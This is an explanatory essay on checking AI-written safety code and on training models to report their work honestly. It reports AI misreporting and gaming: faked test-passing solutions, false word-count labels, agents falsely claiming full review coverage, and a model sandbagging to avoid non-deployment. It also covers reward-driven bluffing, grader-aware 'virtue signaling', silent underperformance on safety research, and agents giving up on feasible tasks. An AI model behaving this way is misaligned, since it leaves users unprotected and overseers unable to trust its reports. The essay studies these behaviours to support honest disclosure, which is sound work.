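In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined where people look when they correct faulty code from Codex. The 30 programmers in the study had up to ten minutes per task. Each did one task with plain code and one with each of two kinds of highlighting. One kind marked the tokens to which Codex had assigned a low probability. The other marked the tokens that most programmers in an earlier group had changed while fixing the same code.

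Highlighting unlikely tokens brought no benefit, and one participant dismissed the highlights as noise. A new variable's name may be unlikely simply because many other names would work. This method might also miss an invented package, since a model can produce the same invented name repeatedly.

Highlighting likely edits directed participants to the right places. They changed or deleted 65% of the highlighted tokens, compared with 47% of the same tokens in plain code. They left the remaining tokens alone roughly 87% of the time, with or without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues report a lower figure of 79% for plain code, but that includes the error-prone tokens. The highlights therefore seem to have drawn attention to likely faults without making participants more suspicious or more careless about the rest of the code.

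Finding the right place did not clearly lead to better programs. The code passed 50% of tests with these highlights and 38% without any, a difference that could be due to chance. In one task, deleting the only highlighted character made the program pass every test but left it wrong for one unusual input. Three of nine people with the highlight made this mistake, as did two of eleven with plain code.

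The method also benefited from fixes that other programmers had already made to the same code, but a new safety tool has no such fixes to draw on. Highlighting needs a faulty line to mark, and a permission check that nothing calls may not contain one.

Running the code gives the user evidence that does not depend on the assistant's opinion. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied an editor that shows the values each line of a program produces next to that line. Eight participants used it, and nine used a version in which they had to run the code themselves. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, settling ties alphabetically. All five solutions the AI offered for this task were wrong.

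Three participants without the live values accepted a wrong solution. One never ran it. Another said that reading the comments was a key reason for choosing it. According to its opening comment, the solution settled ties alphabetically, but the code did not. This participant had run the program on the example provided, which contained a tie, and had not noticed the wrong answer.

On a second task, three people without live values ran out of time before they finished checking the suggestions. Everyone with live values judged the code correctly on both tasks, although some ran out of time while fixing it. The groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.206 on each task).

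A display like this should reveal the missing package in the shutdown guard described earlier, because it would show the program going from the import straight to the error handler. It would show that `stop_agent` is empty only after something called that function.

### People who cannot read the code

All these studies recruited people with some programming experience, and Perry and colleagues excluded anyone who could not interpret a simple loop. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) cites a case study of non-programmers, but they were business users assessing AI-written code for data analysis, which is a different task from judging a safety tool.

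Some programmers rely on the model's knowledge when they work with languages or libraries they don't know well. One participant in Perry and colleagues' study, who was weak at JavaScript, "trusted the machine to know more than I did". A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues usually had to trust the model about unfamiliar libraries, and another developer had released a feature in a language learned within the past month. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* cites a 2026 survey by the software company Sonar, in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing an agent's work.

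Someone who cannot read code is in this position with every program. Diffs and highlighted tokens help them little, so they have to depend on the agent's report and on trying the program. Trying it works well for a button or a web page, where they know what should happen. To test a monitor, they would first have to think of a realistic incident and a safe way to stage it, ideally without relying on the agent that built the monitor.

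## Training models to admit what they did not do

A user who cannot read code relies on the agent's report, so it matters which reports training rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of tests or another language model. If it scores work that looks complete higher than work with an admitted gap, training will favour hiding the gap.

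### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a student who is only 10% sure should still guess, because the guess earns 0.1 points on average.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess is worth p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, and a threshold of 75% requires three. (The paper prints two for the second case, but its formula gives three.)

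| Chance of being right | No penalty | One-point penalty | Three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that is 60% sure of an answer should guess if a wrong answer loses one point, but not if it loses three. Anthropic uses the one-point penalty to score its factual benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering, because without it the model has no information about how cautious to be.

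They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a model's change to a program succeeds if it passes the tests. A model that correctly reports a task as impossible would get the same zero as one that wrote broken code, while a stub or a special case might pass by luck. Giving the model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, since a guess can still earn credit when the search finds nothing.

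Kalai and colleagues argue that a few extra honesty tests will not help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. This may be too pessimistic, because developers choose their own training rewards, and Claude Opus 4.8 improved on factual questions mainly by declining to answer when unsure.

### Graders that reward confident reports

A grader may also never find out whether a work report is true. Yang and colleagues point out that a grader who credits a claim without examining the records is rewarding the report instead of the work. Human ratings can have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models, which learn to predict human ratings, inherit this preference.

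Suppose an agent has built a malware scanner but not the part that isolates infected files. A grader gives 1 point for a report that the scanner is finished, or 0 if it checks the report and finds it false. It gives 0.6 for a report that admits the gap. If the grader checks 20% of reports, the false report earns 0.8 on average and the honest one earns 0.6. The honest report earns more only if the grader checks more than 40% of reports.

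In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a trade-off like this by training small models to review Python functions, half of which contained a planted mistake. A model could answer "correct" for a fixed reward without any check, or it could answer "buggy" and give an input, which earned a reward only if it made the function fail.

On a faulty function, a model can bluff by answering "correct", which earns a reward of b without being checked, or it can honestly report the bug, which earns r if it finds an input that proves the bug. If its chance of finding one is p, the honest answer earns pr on average, so the model should stay honest if pr is greater than b. One of the code models started with a p of 0.735, so the reward for a proven bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

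The prediction held up well. In experiments on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no training run above the threshold collapsed into bluffing nearly all the time, while runs well below it did. Some runs just below it recovered because the model got better at earning the honest reward during training. In a control, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded the honest answer at random, at the same average rate as at the start of training. Every control run below the threshold collapsed, because the model could no longer increase its honest reward by improving.

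In one set of the logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still recover the right answer from the internal activations of a model that had collapsed. Training had changed the model's stated answers more than its ability to work out the right ones.

A developer cannot fix the problem just by rewarding bug reports heavily. When pr was three times b, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. A reviewer trained this way would flag working safety tools as well as those that only look complete.

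Larger models also respond to what they believe a grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

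A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive during training to what the grader was said to reward. These snapshots are not the o3 that customers used, but the result suggests that honest behaviour in a test may depend on whether the model believes somebody is rewarding honesty.

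### How confessions work

If one score has to cover correctness, helpfulness, style and honesty together, a model can gain on the first three by giving up some of the fourth. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate honesty from the rest:

1. The model writes its main answer, and a grader scores it in the usual way.
2. A system message asks for a confession, which is a second output about the first. The model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes anything uncertain.
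3. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone, looking at whether it is complete and accurate.
4. That score affects only the training of the confession. Admitting a failure never lowers the score of the main answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each one, which could fool a grader that counts poorly. In its confession, it reported missing the word counts. Like the function name `detect_all_deception` in the earlier example, the labels describe something the content does not do.

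Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might confess honestly even if it can fool both graders. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing with a fake solution. If passing earns one point, the fake earns 0.5 points on average and the honest attempt earns 0.1, so training favours the fake.

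In the confession, denying the fake might also fool the grader half the time, for an average of 0.5 points. But the model can point to the line that cheats the tests, and checking one line is much easier than searching a whole program for faults. If the grader accepts this admission 90% of the time, admitting earns 0.9 points on average. Any acceptance rate above 50% would make admitting score higher than denying.

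This works only if the two rewards are separate. A model that fakes an answer earns an expected total of 1.0 points if it denies the fake and 1.4 if it admits it. If admitting the fake also lost the model the points for its main answer, the expected total would drop to 0.9, less than for denying it.

Even under ideal conditions, the model in this example still submits the fake. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, and presents them mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis. The user does not see a confession unless a developer requests it with a system message and builds a way to display it. A company could turn confessions into disclosure by requesting one after every coding task and showing the user each goal that the code failed to meet.

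### What confession training achieved

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess to misbehaviour and tested it on 12 evaluations, most of them unlike its training tasks. The evaluations covered following instructions, resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, and answering factual questions. In one, the task was impossible because a script had to run in essentially zero seconds. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the work, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of the 12 evaluations.

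On average across the evaluations, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, not of violations, so the share of violations left unconfessed would be higher. It would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of its responses, and 22% if it did so in a fifth of them.

Figures from the five evaluations of factual accuracy show the difference. The table gives shares of all responses, which add up to only 95.3%, so the calculations below the table are approximate.

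| | Confessed to a false statement | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a false statement | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer did not | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model did not confess to about 7% of its false answers (2.9 out of 42.1). About 22% of its confessions were false alarms, admitting mistakes it had not made. In a safety tool, a few false alarms matter less than a missed fault, but users who see many may stop reading the confessions.

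In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the main answer and the confession on the word-count task. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, so the grader caught fewer and fewer failures. But the model confessed more and more often, until it admitted nearly all of its failures to the same grader. This supports the argument that an admission is easier to verify than the original work, at least when the fault is as simple as a wrong word count.

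In a later analysis, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to state outright that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure.

Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted to giving wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. The missing reason would still matter to a user, as it did when GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research without telling anyone.

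A model also cannot confess an error it has not noticed. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or genuine confusion. In the shutdown guard described earlier, a model that reread its code would probably notice that `stop_agent` is empty. But if it believed that `agent_truth_monitor` was a real package, it would list the deception check as complete in its confession. To catch that error, it would need to look up the package before confessing.

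A small reproduction by an independent researcher supports the importance of checking. The researcher trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on the same kind of word-count task. A smaller model graded the answers, and a program that counted the words graded the confessions. The model rarely wrote sentences of the right length, but its confessions became more honest over 100 training steps. When the researcher told various models to number every word before confessing, most of the wrong confessions disappeared, which suggests that those models had been failing to count rather than hiding the result.

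The reproduction also tested whether confessions stayed honest under pressure. They did when the system prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failed answers would count against the model. But when the prompt told the model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it confessed honestly in only about 3% of the cases where it had failed. The experiment was less natural than OpenAI's because the model did not discover the false-label trick by itself, and the researcher had to ask it to write a word count after each sentence.

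### Objections to confessions

Critics worry most about graders that make the same mistake every time, because consistent mistakes teach the model what it can get away with, while random ones tend to cancel out over many training examples. Suppose a model has subtly altered the test for a safety tool, and the grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing by itself but a 5% chance of misunderstanding a truthful explanation and marking it as wrong. The model then scores better by confessing a few trivial faults and leaving out the alteration.

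The OpenAI researchers replied that a model can rarely predict with certainty what the grader will miss, so admitting the fault is safer. They are also trying giving graders more computing time than the model and heavily penalising the omission of any tampering or judgement call. These measures should work for an empty function, which a grader can identify by reading the code. They are less convincing for faults that the grader could not recognise even after a long search, since it could not penalise a model for omitting them.

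It is also unclear whether the training made GPT-5 Thinking more honest. The model already confessed fairly well beforehand. When the researchers reviewed its mistaken confessions from before and after the training, they found no deliberate omissions. If the model was not concealing anything to begin with, the improvement may have come from greater thoroughness.

The researchers replied that they had graded the evaluations with different questions from those used in training, so the model had probably not just learned to please one grader. They accepted that thoroughness might explain the gains, but did not rule out an increase in honesty. They also cited the weak-grader experiment, where the model learned a deceptive trick during training and still learned to confess it. But they had not run the same training without the confession reward. They expected confessions to be less accurate without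 it, while their main critic expected accuracy to stay level or even improve.

A user whose access check is missing a function benefits nearly as much from a more thorough report as from a more honest one. The difference matters more if a future model has a reason to hide something, because making an honest model more thorough is no evidence that the same training would work on a dishonest one.

Some of the apparent benefit of confessions comes simply from asking for them. A chart in the Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* compares the violations that GPT-5 admitted in its main answer with those it admitted in a confession afterwards, but the model was asked to report its failures only in the confession. The Center also warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train away the behaviour they reveal, because a model that misbehaves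 and conceals it would escape correction.

### Other ways to teach self-reporting

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) trains models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The researchers hoped that this habit would carry over to hidden objectives, so that an auditor could find out what a model was trying to do by asking it. In each training example, the model first answers a factual question, falsely in half of the examples, and then has to answer truthfully when asked whether it lied.

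When the researchers trained models only on the honest admissions, without the false answers, later tests showed almost no effect, probably because the models already admitted their mistakes in this setting. But Chaurasia, Tan and Li report in *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on-policy* that including the false answers leads models to make more factual mistakes on similar questions. A method that teaches an assistant to admit inventing packages would not be worth using if it also taught the assistant to invent more of them.

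In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of honesty methods tested on a varied set of dishonest models. The research summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, reports that training on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65% across five test settings. Training on self-reports alone raised it to 52%. Both are large improvements, especially since some of the models had been trained to lie about particular facts, but a model that is honest 65% of the time still needs checking.

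The researchers also tried giving the model a specially marked section, like a confession, for honest statements only. This did no better than making the assistant more honest in general, and the marked section contained the same lies as the ordinary answers. The result is evidence against the idea that a separate output will be honest just because training never rewards lies there. The confession researchers still think larger-scale training might make such an output honest.

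Asking a model to judge its own answer often works without special training. In Anthropic's comparison, models that classified their own statements as true or false scored 0.82 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) calls self-classification a strong baseline for models trained to censor certain topics. General honesty training improved self-classification for one model in that study but not for another.

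Training a model to detect lies has been less successful. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies told by open models, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of lie. The trained detectors barely did better than untrained models with a suitable prompt, and larger untrained models often beat them. A detector trained on invented packages might therefore be little help in catching an agent's false claim that it had tested a backup.

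Researchers can also mistake other effects of training for honesty. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training models on answers about an author's sex changed how they later answered questions about topics that the Chinese state censors, but the change was the same whether the training labels were true or false. Researchers who used only true labels might have credited the change to honesty.

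### Learning to look candid

A model trained with a grader that rewards candour can learn to sound candid without being candid. Anthropic found signs of this in a version of Claude Mythos 5, in coding exercises where a language model graded the agent's behaviour. The company used a tool that translates internal activations into words and found that the model's awareness of a grader grew during training, though the model almost never wrote it down. Usually the model only seemed to register that a grader existed, but sometimes it seemed to consider how to exploit the grader.

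To test whether the awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic first isolated a pattern of activity that represented being graded, by comparing the model's activations on a phrase such as "The Assistant is writing code" with its activations on a version that said the code would be graded. It then suppressed the pattern while the model worked, weakly enough that the quality of the model's writing barely changed.

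Three habits became less common in the model's messages to the user:

- flagging minor decisions as "judgment calls"
- praising its own conduct, which Anthropic calls "virtue signaling"
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

The model's behaviour scores also fell, which fits the idea that it had learned these habits because graders rewarded them. As far as Anthropic could tell without measuring it, the code itself stayed much the same.

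Anthropic describes the effects as mainly superficial and sees no cause for concern about the model's alignment. This is reasonable, since nothing in the experiment showed the model hiding serious failures. But the habits could make a report look more careful than it is. A user who reads four notes about file names and default colours may assume the agent would also have mentioned an empty `stop_agent` function.

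Anthropic found much less awareness of a grader in real coding sessions at the company, so some of the habits may be weaker there. When it rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits declined but awareness of the grader fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also encourage the habits. The experiment did not measure whether suppressing the pattern made the model disclose important failures less often, which would be the most useful thing to know about a safety tool.

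### Rewarding accurate reports and justified stopping

A more direct approach would be to reward agents for accurate work reports. None of the 2026 studies described here trained a coding agent this way, but existing measures could supply the reward. One is FaithDetector, which compares an agent's claims with its records. Another comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on reviewing collections of files, including a billing service that needed a security audit. Nothing was missing or broken, and all the files fitted into each model's working memory.

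Smyth and colleagues used each session's log to check which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared nowhere else. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of sessions. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either falsely claimed to have covered everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

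The log is a good basis for a reward because the agent cannot change it by writing a more persuasive report. What the developer rewards still matters, as two of the models show.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed full coverage | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |

A reward that penalised only false claims would favour Grok, even though Grok left users misinformed in 76% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59% for Opus 5. Training on such a reward could produce agents that claim very little, because a report with one vague but true statement would score higher for accuracy than a detailed report with nine true statements and one false one. The grader must also check for omissions, which is why the confession format starts by listing everything the answer should have achieved.

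Training agents to stop at infeasible tasks raises a similar problem. *AgentAbstain* (2026) notes that tests of tool-using agents rarely reward stopping, and that earlier research on declining to answer covered single text questions. Its benchmark includes legitimate tasks that turn out to be impossible or harmful, sometimes only after the agent has started. It measures whether agents stop, so developers would still have to build their own training tasks.

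Those tasks would need to include feasible ones that look difficult. Suppose an agent earns one point for finishing a feasible task or for correctly reporting an infeasible one. If it thinks a task has a 30% chance of being infeasible, and it could finish a feasible version half the time, trying earns an average of 0.35 points (0.7 × 0.5) and reporting the task as infeasible earns 0.3. Doubling the reward for correct reports would raise the second figure to 0.6, and the agent would give up on a task that was probably feasible. An agent that called every hard safety tool impossible would leave its user without one. Bottman and Oblomkov's code models made the same kind of mistake when the reward for finding bugs was too high.

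## How an assistant should flag a safety tool that does not work

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These give general rules about honesty, which an assistant has to apply by clearly warning anyone about to rely on a broken tool.

### What the published rules ask for

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Two rules in the October 2025 version apply directly to code that looks complete but does not work. A model that cannot carry out an instruction should say so and follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if it cannot proceed. It should also avoid "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". An agent that knows `stop_agent` is empty and leaves this out of its report breaks the second rule, even if every sentence in the report is true. So does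 a model that does worse work without saying so because it disapproves of the project, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did.

Developers and users can override the honesty rule with explicit instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a bot to hide which model it is built on, and OpenAI accepts an evasive answer. By the same logic, a company could tell its assistant not to discuss the weaknesses of its security product. OpenAI's usage policies may forbid such deception. OpenAI also promises "trustworthy safety-critical information" in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, and encourages other developers to do the same but does not require it.

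In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October, it reorganised the Spec around five values, as its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. One of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, and another, care, includes doing work that people can rely on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

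*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section under which models should support human oversight and flag any evidence that it is compromised. The section concerns oversight of OpenAI's own models, so it would clearly apply to a shutdown guard that cannot shut anything down if the guarded agent were one of them. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

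Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Transcripts are easier to check against rules than against virtues, but good character may help more in situations no rule covers. Anthropic's tests show more concretely what the company expects. Under its code-summary test, a summary is misleading if it leaves out a failure. But neither a rule against omissions nor good character specifies what a warning about a broken safety tool should contain.

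### What a useful disclosure contains

Before turning on a safety tool, a user needs to know which part is missing and why, what that leaves unprotected, what the assistant has run, and what would make the tool work. The reason a part is missing largely determines what the user can do about it.

| Reason | Example | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten | `stop_agent` has an empty body | Have somebody write it |
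| Unavailable here | A script to cut off cloud access has no credentials | Supply the credentials |
| Beyond known methods | A detector that never misses a lie | Accept one that misses some, or check something narrower |
| Impossible in principle | A function that decides, for every program, whether it will ever do harm | Restrict which programs may run, or block any that the checker cannot clear |

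When an assistant flags a safety tool that does not work, it should explain the problem with the tool's intended job as well as any problem with the package. If it tells the user only that `agent_truth_monitor` does not exist, the user may waste time looking for another package that catches every lie.

The assistant should explain what could happen to the user because the protection is missing. For someone who cannot read code, "If the agent lies about deleting your backups, nothing will stop it" is much clearer than "`is_deceptive` never executes".

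Yang and colleagues propose that an assistant claiming success should state which version of the code it checked, under what conditions, what record supports the claim and what remains unverified. One of their cases shows why the conditions matter. An agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the 19-millisecond result with its conditions and adding that startup in the real program still needs to be checked.

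This advice comes from studying reports that went wrong, and Yang and colleagues have not tested whether it improves readers' decisions. Pointing to the exact part that does not work has some experimental support, since highlighting likely faults directed programmers to the right places, though it did not clearly lead to better programs. The advice to give the reason, the missing protection and the remedy is an inference from what users have to decide next.

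### Tying each claim to a record

Hasan and Biswas studied safety failures of coding agents in published research and GitHub incidents for *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026). Their categories include fabricated evidence and false assurances. According to Yang and colleagues, they recommend tying status reports to records of the commands an agent ran, the lines it changed and checks of the resulting state. For a shutdown guard, the claims and records might look like this:

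| Claim | Record to show |
|---|---|
| The package is not on PyPI | The registry lookup and its date |
| `stop_agent` is no longer empty | The changed lines |
| The guard stopped the test agent | A check that the agent's process has ended |
| The guard works with the real agent | None yet, so the assistant should describe this as untested |

A record has to match the claim it supports. The guard's own output, "STOPPED", would not support the third claim, just as the plugin's test result did not show that the plugin would start in the real program.

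### Where to put it

A fault that leaves the user unprotected belongs in the first sentence of the reply. Some developers only skim an agent's summary and could easily miss a warning after six paragraphs about new features. When an account of side effects would be long, OpenAI's 2025 Spec similarly recommends giving the key points first and a detailed record on request.

The assistant should also put the warning in the code, both beside the missing part and in the function's description, because whoever opens the file later will probably not have access to the conversation.

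The assistant should also include the flag in any document it passes on, such as a README, a change description or notes for another agent. Yang and colleagues point out that a false claim may never be checked again once it passes review, because whoever continues the work reads the report instead of retracing the work. They recommend that progress records list completed work with its evidence and list pending checks separately. In one of their cases, an agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10. Correcting the number in the conversation was not enough, because the agent had also written the wrong number in a project file.

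### Failing open and failing closed

A stub can hide a missing safety check or make it obvious. These two versions of a malware scanner are equally unfinished:

```python
def scan(file):
    return "safe"
```

```python
def scan(file):
    raise NotImplementedError("Malware scan not written; file NOT checked")
```

The first clears every file, while the second raises an error that explains what is missing.

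The error has to reach somebody, though. Suppose an assistant replaced `pass` with `raise NotImplementedError` in the original guard's `stop_agent` and changed nothing else. If the guard ever detected a lie, it would call `stop_agent`, but the broad `except` clause would catch the error and the guard would return "SAFE".

A tool fails open if it lets things through when its check cannot run, and fails closed if it blocks them. Failing open can happen by accident. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added a filter to keep certain saved sessions out of a list. Under one condition, the code returned before identifying the sessions to exclude, so the filter excluded nothing. The recorded tests had passed, and the agent had reported that the filter worked. The stakes were low in this case, but the same mistake in a check for banned users would let all of them in.

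When code looks complete but does not work, failing closed also makes the fault visible. Users will complain within minutes about a login check that refuses everyone, but one that admits everyone may go unnoticed for months.

But blocking can be dangerous too. If an electronic lock on a fire exit stays shut when the power fails, it traps people inside. If an AI agent controls the cooling of a chemical reactor, stopping the agent whenever the guard has an error could let the reactor overheat. It would be better to switch to a simple fixed cooling program and alert an operator. An assistant often cannot tell from the code which failure would be worse, so it should ask before choosing.

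### The shutdown guard, rewritten

Suppose a user asks an assistant to get the original guard ready for use. The assistant can make the guard check one fact that the agent might lie about, but it cannot build a detector that catches every lie. This version checks that a backup exists and assumes that the agent is a process started by Python's `subprocess` module.

```python
from pathlib import Path

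BACKUP = Path("/backups/customers.db")

def stop_agent(agent):
    """Kill the agent's process and wait for it to end."""
    agent.kill()
    agent.wait(timeout=10)

def guard(agent, message):
    """Stop the agent if the backup is missing or empty.

    NOT COVERED: deception. This function ignores the message.
    """
    try:
        backup_present = BACKUP.stat().st_size > 0
    except OSError:
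        backup_present = False   # could not check, so fail closed
    if not backup_present:
        stop_agent(agent)
        return "STOPPED"
    return "BACKUP PRESENT"
```

`agent.wait` raises an error if the agent's process has not ended after ten seconds, so the guard cannot return "STOPPED" while the process is still running. "BACKUP PRESENT" replaces "SAFE" because it describes what the guard checked.

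The known bad input is the original example, in which the backup is gone and the agent sends "All backups are intact." The tests use pytest, a Python testing tool, and replace the agent with a harmless process that sleeps for a minute.

```python
import subprocess
import sys
import shutdown_guard

def still_running(backup, monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(shutdown_guard, "BACKUP", backup)
    agent = subprocess.Popen(
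        [sys.executable, "-c", "import time; time.sleep(60)"])
    try:
        shutdown_guard.guard(agent, "All backups are intact.")
        return agent.poll() is None
    finally:
        agent.kill()

def test_missing_backup_stops_agent(tmp_path, monkeypatch):
    assert not still_running(tmp_path / "missing.db", monkeypatch)

def test_present_backup_leaves_agent_alone(tmp_path, monkeypatch):
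    backup = tmp_path / "customers.db"
    backup.write_text("data")
    assert still_running(backup, monkeypatch)
```

The first test would fail if `stop_agent` were still empty, because it checks the process rather than the word "STOPPED". The second test would fail if the guard stopped every agent.

If both tests passed, the assistant could reply:

> Your original guard isn't safe to rely on, because it returns "SAFE" without checking anything and can't stop the agent. I found no package called `agent_truth_monitor` on PyPI today, the guard treats the resulting error as "SAFE", and `stop_agent` is empty. I can't supply the deception check, because no known method catches every lie. I've replaced it with a narrower check that kills the agent if your customer backup is missing or empty. Other lies will still get through. In two tests with a dummy process, the new guard killed it when the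 backup was missing and left it running when the backup was there. I haven't tested your real agent or confirmed that your main program calls `guard`. The check runs only when the agent sends a message, and it won't detect a backup with the wrong contents or stop other programs the agent has started. Any code that checks for "SAFE" will need changing. Before you switch this on, where is your backup stored, and could killing the agent partway through a task cause damage?

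The reply is fairly long, but a user who stops after the first two sentences still learns the most important fact.

### When the user believes in the guard

Flagging a broken guard is harder when the user wrote it, is proud of it and asks only for a small improvement, such as a log with the time of each check. The log would be easy to add, but a page of timestamped "SAFE" entries would make the broken guard more convincing.

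OpenAI's 2025 Spec compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back but respects the user's final decision. The 2026 version, as quoted by Mowshowitz, tells the model to consider how the user might respond to consequences they overlooked, without treating its prediction as the user's decision. In one example, a user might regret sending an angry email. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious and teach little about difficult cases. The guard is a harder case than the email because its author may reject the warning even after thinking about it.

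The assistant can add the log in a way that shows the problem:

```python
    except Exception as error:
        logging.error("CHECK DID NOT RUN: %r", error)
        return "SAFE"
```

This does what the user asked and leaves the guard's decisions unchanged. Every entry will record that the check did not run. The assistant should still explain the fault itself, because the user may never open the log:

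> Your guard isn't checking messages. Python can't find `agent_truth_monitor`, and the guard reports "SAFE" after any error. You can confirm that the module is missing by running `python -c "import agent_truth_monitor"` on the computer that runs the guard. `stop_agent` is also empty, so the guard couldn't stop the agent even if it caught a lie. I've added the log you asked for, which records each check that didn't run, but I haven't changed how the guard behaves. Shall I write the stop function and make the guard block the agent when a check fails?

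The command lets the user check the problem themselves instead of taking the assistant's word over their own. If the import fails, they will see the same error the assistant saw.

The user may still decide to keep the guard as it is. The assistant can accept that decision without agreeing to describe the guard as working. If the user asks for a README stating that the guard detects deception, the assistant should offer an accurate description instead, since other people may rely on it.

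### Objections to flagging

Users may ignore warnings if they see too many. OpenAI's 2025 Spec similarly warns that constant permission requests can train people to approve everything automatically. Notes about trivial choices can also make a report look more candid than it is. The assistant should therefore open with only the faults that would change what the user does, and put the rest in a short list or in the code. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that the depth of checking should depend on the decision at stake. In one of their cases, a comparison of folders was still usable despite a miscount. In another, an agent reported that a proposed change contained a fix, but the change had merged an hour before the fix existed, so a reader could have believed the project was repaired.

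Too much caution also hides progress. One agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places but had missed one. The accurate correction was to keep the claim for the places that worked and flag the one that did not, because withdrawing the whole claim would have told the user less.

Some users only want a sketch or a piece of fiction. OpenAI's 2025 Spec allows a model to make up official statistics for a satirical article when the user asks for them, and a novelist who wants convincing-looking code for a thriller does not need an explanation of lie detection. For a sketch, it is enough to include a one-sentence warning in the reply and make the unwritten functions raise errors. These steps are worth the small effort because people reuse sketches, and a prototype can end up labeled "production-grade", as the Cloudflare homeserver was.

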